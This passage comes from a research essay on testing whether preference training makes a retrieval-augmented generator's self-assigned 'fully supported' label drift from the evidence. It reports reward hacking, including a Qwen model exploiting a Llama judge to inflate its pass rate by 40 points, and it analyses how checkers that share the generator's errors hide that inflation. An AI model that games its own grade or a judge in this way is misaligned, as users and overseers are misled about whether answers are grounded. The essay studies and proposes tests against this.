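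A model can also learn to exploit a separate grader. When Zhou trained a Qwen model against a Llama judge, the judged pass rate ended 40 points above the true accuracy. A separate grader isn't necessarily much more accurate, either. Yang and colleagues trained a grader the same size as their model on 500,000 of its solutions, and it scored 78.9 on their F1 measure, compared with 77.6 for the model's own score. The separate grader also needs a second model in memory and another reading of every answer, whereas the self-score needs at most one extra token.

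Hiding labels from voters is also easy, but users lose a warning that may be useful. A developer could limit the loss by hiding labels only in the comparisons that collect votes and showing them after the user votes.

| Measure | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the label | a small change to the loss | the label drifts through shared weights |
| Separate grader | a second model reads every answer | answers exploit its mistakes |
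| Hiding the label from voters | users vote without the warning | votes favour answers that sound supported |
| Rewarding an accurate label | an outside verdict on each rewarded label | the label copies the check's mistakes |
| Reading the passage before the answer | one more note for each question and passage | the grader misreads the passage |

The outside verdicts are likely to be the largest expense, especially if people provide them. Zhu calls the RefGRPO bonus free, but only because the training data already showed which queries were correct. A RAG developer could check a random sample of answers and give the accuracy bonus only on those. If the generator can't tell which answers will be sampled, the label with the highest expected reward is the same as if every answer were checked. The training signal is weaker, though Rentschler and Roberts needed correct answers on only a tenth of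 their prompts to keep a self-judging model stable.

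## How to test whether the label still follows the evidence

None of these measures is certain to work, so a developer has to keep testing the label during training. The share of answers that the generator marks as fully supported is the easiest figure to collect, but it rises both when the answers improve and when the grading becomes more lenient.

Suppose people check 1,000 answers from before training and 1,000 from after it:

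| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with support | 600 | 620 |
| Supported answers marked "fully supported" | 540 (90%) | 608 (98%) |
| Unsupported answers marked "fully supported" | 80 of 400 (20%) | 266 of 380 (70%) |
| All answers marked "fully supported" | 620 (62%) | 874 (87%) |
| Marked answers that have support | 87% | 70% |
| Unmarked answers that lack support | 84% | 90% |

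The marked share rose by 25 points, but real support rose by only two points. The false-support rate rose from 20% to 70%, and the share of marks that were correct fell from 87% to 70%. The last row could mislead a team that audits only the warnings, because the warnings became more accurate even though the generator now withholds its mark from only 114 unsupported answers, down from 320.

Ordinary measures of answer quality may not reveal a change in how well the evidence supports an answer. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for grounding. The training changed 90% of its answers to ASQA questions, but the scores for correctness, word overlap and number of citations hardly moved. The researchers don't claim that grounding improved, or that these scores would miss a real improvement.

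### Outside checks at every checkpoint

The basic test compares the label with an outside check on questions that play no part in training:

1. Before training, set aside a sample of questions with their retrieved passages.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), have the generator answer the questions and label its answers, with the same decoding settings that users will get.
3. Have the outside checker compare every answer with its passage, including the unmarked ones, without seeing the generator's label or knowing which checkpoint wrote the answer.
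4. Among the answers that the checker finds unsupported, calculate the share that the generator marked as fully supported.
5. Have each checkpoint also grade a fixed set of answers from before training.

A higher false-support rate on the old answers suggests grade inflation, while a rise only on the new answers suggests grader exploitation. The original model can also grade the new answers, because the label is the next token after the text, and this helps separate the two effects.

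Hiding the label from the checker matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they have seen. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, assessors who saw GPT-4o's label first agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for assessors who judged from scratch. The two groups judged different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference.

A single early test can also miss a later decline. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to check claims with a search engine. When the reward didn't depend on which evidence the model chose, one model's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then fell.

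### How many answers to check

Only unsupported answers count towards the false-support rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about

$$
n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}
$$

unsupported answers at each checkpoint. For a rise from 10% to 20%, that is 196, or about 200. If 40% of answers are unsupported, the checker has to read about 500 to find them, and if only 10% are, about 2,000.

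Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 unsupported answers, while a dozen would usually be enough to detect the jump from 20% to 70% in the table. Frequent testing also raises the risk of at least one false alarm, to as much as 40% over ten checkpoints. Cutting the risk per test to 0.5% keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but raises the 200-answer requirement to about 330. These figures hold only if the answers are independent, so a developer should not count several sentences from one biography as separate cases.

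### Swapping the passage

The passage swap tests directly whether the label depends on the evidence. The tester takes an answer that its passage supports, keeps the text of the answer, replaces the passage with one that doesn't support it, and has the generator grade the answer again. The average drop over $n$ answers is

$$
D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,p(\text{fully} \mid x_i, d_i, a_i) - p(\text{fully} \mid x_i, d_i', a_i)\,\big]
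$$

where $x_i$ is the question, $a_i$ the answer, $d_i$ the original passage and $d_i'$ the replacement. If the generator in the table treated swapped pairs like its own unsupported answers, $D$ would be 70 points before training (90% minus 20%) and 28 points afterwards (98% minus 70%). A label that ignored the passage would give a drop of zero.

The result depends heavily on the replacement. The models that Verma tested caught nearly every citation to an unrelated case but often missed a citation to the wrong page of the right case. When the replacement was another case cited in the same court opinion, they caught 74% to 93% of the swaps. A generator could therefore pass an easy swap test and still accept most of its own mistakes, because those are usually on the right subject.

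A good test set includes several kinds of replacement evidence, and *LatentAudit* (2026) is a useful example. For each dataset, *LatentAudit* paired each of 400 supported answers with four kinds of evidence: the original, a contradiction, a passage on a similar topic from the wrong source, and a passage with weak or incomplete support. For the question about *The Lie*, the passage from the wrong source could describe a different book with a similar title.

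Real passages are safer replacements than rewritten ones. When Verma had a language model make subtle changes to legal text, the model often altered parts unrelated to the citation being tested. Real replacements can still support the answer by chance, so someone should check a sample.

A Self-RAG generator's relevance token comes between the passage and the answer. If the tester swaps the passage but leaves "relevant" in place, the support label may follow that token instead of the new passage, so the generator should grade relevance again before it grades support. The test should also include true answers, because a generator that relies on its memory may mark them as supported whatever the new passage contains.

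### Questions with no answer in the passages

Another test uses short factual questions whose passages don't contain the answer. The generator should decline to answer or mark its answer "no support". Any "fully supported" label on an attempted answer is an error, so people only need to confirm once that the passages lack the answers, and don't have to judge each new output. If the generator attempts every question, 200 such questions supply the 200 unsupported answers at every checkpoint.

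The developer should run this test with the full number of candidate answers, because choosing among ten gives the generator ten chances to mislabel one. The result applies only to questions where the search fails, so this test can't replace the ordinary held-out sample.

The *Veri-R1* experiments include a similar case, since their models could label a claim "not enough information". When He and colleagues rewarded the correct label, accuracy on these claims improved in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. For the Qwen model, accuracy rose from 42% to 67% on one dataset and from 64% to 90% on another. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model less likely to report that evidence is missing. However, more confident "support" and "refute" verdicts were more often right, which was not true of "not enough information" verdicts.

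### Calibration of the label's probability

The probability behind the label can reveal changes that the label itself hides. If the generator gives "fully supported" a probability of 80% on a group of answers, about 80% of them should have support. To measure the calibration error, a tester sorts answers by probability into groups and calculates

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{supported share}_b - \text{average probability}_b\,\big|
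$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. If the generator samples its labels from these probabilities, the average probability in the table is close to the marked share. After training that is 87%, against 62% real support, so the calibration error is at least 25 points.

The tester needs to measure discrimination as well as calibration error, because a generator that gave every answer a probability of 60% would be perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers had support. AUROC, for example, measures discrimination as the chance that a supported answer gets a higher probability than an unsupported one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

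In a related experiment, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. They then had each version judge whether its own answers were correct and read the probability of "Yes". These are the results for trivia questions with retrieved documents and for grade-school mathematics:

| | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, maths |
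|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.863 | 0.158 | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.924 | 0.066 | 0.897 | 0.030 |
| GRPO | 0.886 | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.052 |
| DPO | 0.850 | 0.123 | 0.629 | 0.047 |

After DPO, the calibration error in mathematics fell even though the model became much worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. About 94% of its answers were correct, so high confidence in nearly all of them was close to calibrated, and a developer who tracked only calibration error would have seen an improvement.

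According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the full results are milder. Average calibration error across seven tasks fell with all three methods, and only DPO lowered average AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.785. The benchmarks had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model's own grade determines the reward.

AUROC and calibration together help show whether a label can be repaired. If training adds the same amount to the log-odds of every "fully supported" label, the ranking of answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change but calibration gets worse. The developer can then correct the label by requiring a higher probability. If AUROC has fallen, no threshold will restore the lost information. Even a good ranking is hard to use when the probabilities bunch together. In the original Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to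 0.9 increased the share of trivia answers below it only from 25% to 31%.

### How reliable outside checkers are

People can't read every answer at every checkpoint, so most developers will use a language model to check them. Ding and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and eight cheaper scoring methods against human support labels from four datasets.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8, AUROC | Best cheaper method, AUROC |
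|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |

None of the cheaper methods was best on all four datasets. One NLI model scored 0.90 on AttributedQA but 0.53 on LFQA, which is close to guessing. Claude Opus 4.8's score did not drop that far on any dataset, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. It saw at most 1,500 characters of evidence and had no room to reason, so it might do better with looser limits.

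Other recent comparisons are more encouraging. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one human annotator on 90% of claims and with another on 95%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 82% and 94%, a 12-point difference that shows how much the result depends on the annotator and the sample. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with one human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

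Small average biases also seem common. On 50 answers in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1's average support scores were 0.02 and 0.06 higher than those of two human experts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences this small matter little when comparing systems, but an average can hide a serious weakness on one kind of answer.

In these results, good checkers agree with people roughly 80% to 95% of the time on fairly clear claims, and much less often on difficult ones. These figures are a better guide than the 90% agreement that Asai and colleagues found for GPT-4 on 20 cases, but a developer still has to test the checker on the kind of answers it will grade. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a sensible procedure. The team labelled 540 examples to tune the judge's prompt and another 108 to test it. Claude Opus 5 agreed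 most closely with the human labels but was too expensive to run on the full dataset.

### When the checker shares the generator's errors

If the checker's errors are unrelated to the generator's, they mainly make changes harder to detect. Suppose 40% of answers are unsupported, the checker mislabels 10% of supported answers and 10% of unsupported ones, and the generator marks 90% of supported answers as fully supported. A real rise in the false-support rate from 10% to 20% would then appear as a rise from 21% to 30%. Detecting it would take about 400 answers that the checker labels unsupported, twice the earlier number.

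Shared errors are worse because the checker misses the same answers that the generator wrongly marked. Take the 1,000 answers in the first table, and suppose the checker passes 80% of the generator's false "fully supported" marks but gets everything else right:

| | Before, real | Before, measured | After, real | After, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with support | 60% | 66% | 62% | 83% |
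| Marked answers that have support | 87% | 97% | 70% | 94% |
| False-support rate | 20% | 5% | 70% | 32% |

The developer would see support rise by 17 points and the marks stay about 94% accurate. The measured false-support rate would still rise, but to less than half its real level. If the checker shared all of the generator's lenient errors, the measured rate would be zero both times.

A second checker may not help. Ding and colleagues found that, on 160 of their items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Both models were acting as checkers, so this doesn't show how often a checker shares a generator's errors. But Zhou's trained model produced wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted, and only a hidden check against the known answers showed that accuracy hadn't improved.

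People can look for shared errors by rechecking a random sample of the answers that both the generator and the checker passed. In this example, 11% of those answers lack support before training and 26% afterwards. A sample of 200 would contain about 21 unsupported answers before training and 52 afterwards.

### An experiment on the central claim

A direct test would train one generator that writes reflection tokens on preferences in three ways, using the same questions, number of pairs and training steps for each. In the first round, all three arms would draw their pairs from the same pool of answers. Later rounds would use new answers from each trained model, so that the generator could exploit its own grading.

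| Arm | What picks the better answer | Are the label tokens in the loss? | Expected result if the risk is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label trained | the generator's own label | yes | false-support rate rises on old and new answers |
| Label masked | the generator's own label | no | little change on old answers, possible rise on new ones |
| Outside check | a separate checker that reads only the answer and passage | yes | little change on either |

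The first and second arms differ only in masking, and the first and third differ only in how the pairs are chosen. A fourth arm, with both an outside check and masked labels, would show whether combining the two precautions helps.

At every checkpoint, the team would measure the false-support rate on at least 200 unsupported answers and repeat the passage swap. The checker that chooses pairs in the third arm shouldn't also measure the results, since the generator may have learned to exploit it. People should judge the answers from the start and end of training, and a model could judge those from the checkpoints in between. Each arm needs about five runs with different random seeds, because Zhou's Gemma model inflated its pass rate in only three of five runs.

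The strongest evidence against the risk would be a false-support rate that stays steady in the label-trained arm while the share of marked answers rises and human checkers find that real support rises with it. The passage swap should also lower the label as much as it did before training. If the share of marked answers doesn't rise, the training may have been too weak to test the claim.

The rate also has to be measured precisely enough to show whether it stayed steady. With a rate of 10% and 200 unsupported answers before and after training, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about plus or minus 6 points, so the result of a single run couldn't rule out a rise of 5 points. With 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 across the five finished runs, the interval narrows to just under plus or minus 3 points, or somewhat more if the runs differ a lot. The team should decide before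 training how large a rise would matter.

The false-support rate could also rise just as much in the outside-check arm. That would still be bad for users, but it would count against the claim that self-grading is the cause, because preference training would have made the label less reliable even when the label didn't affect which answer was chosen.
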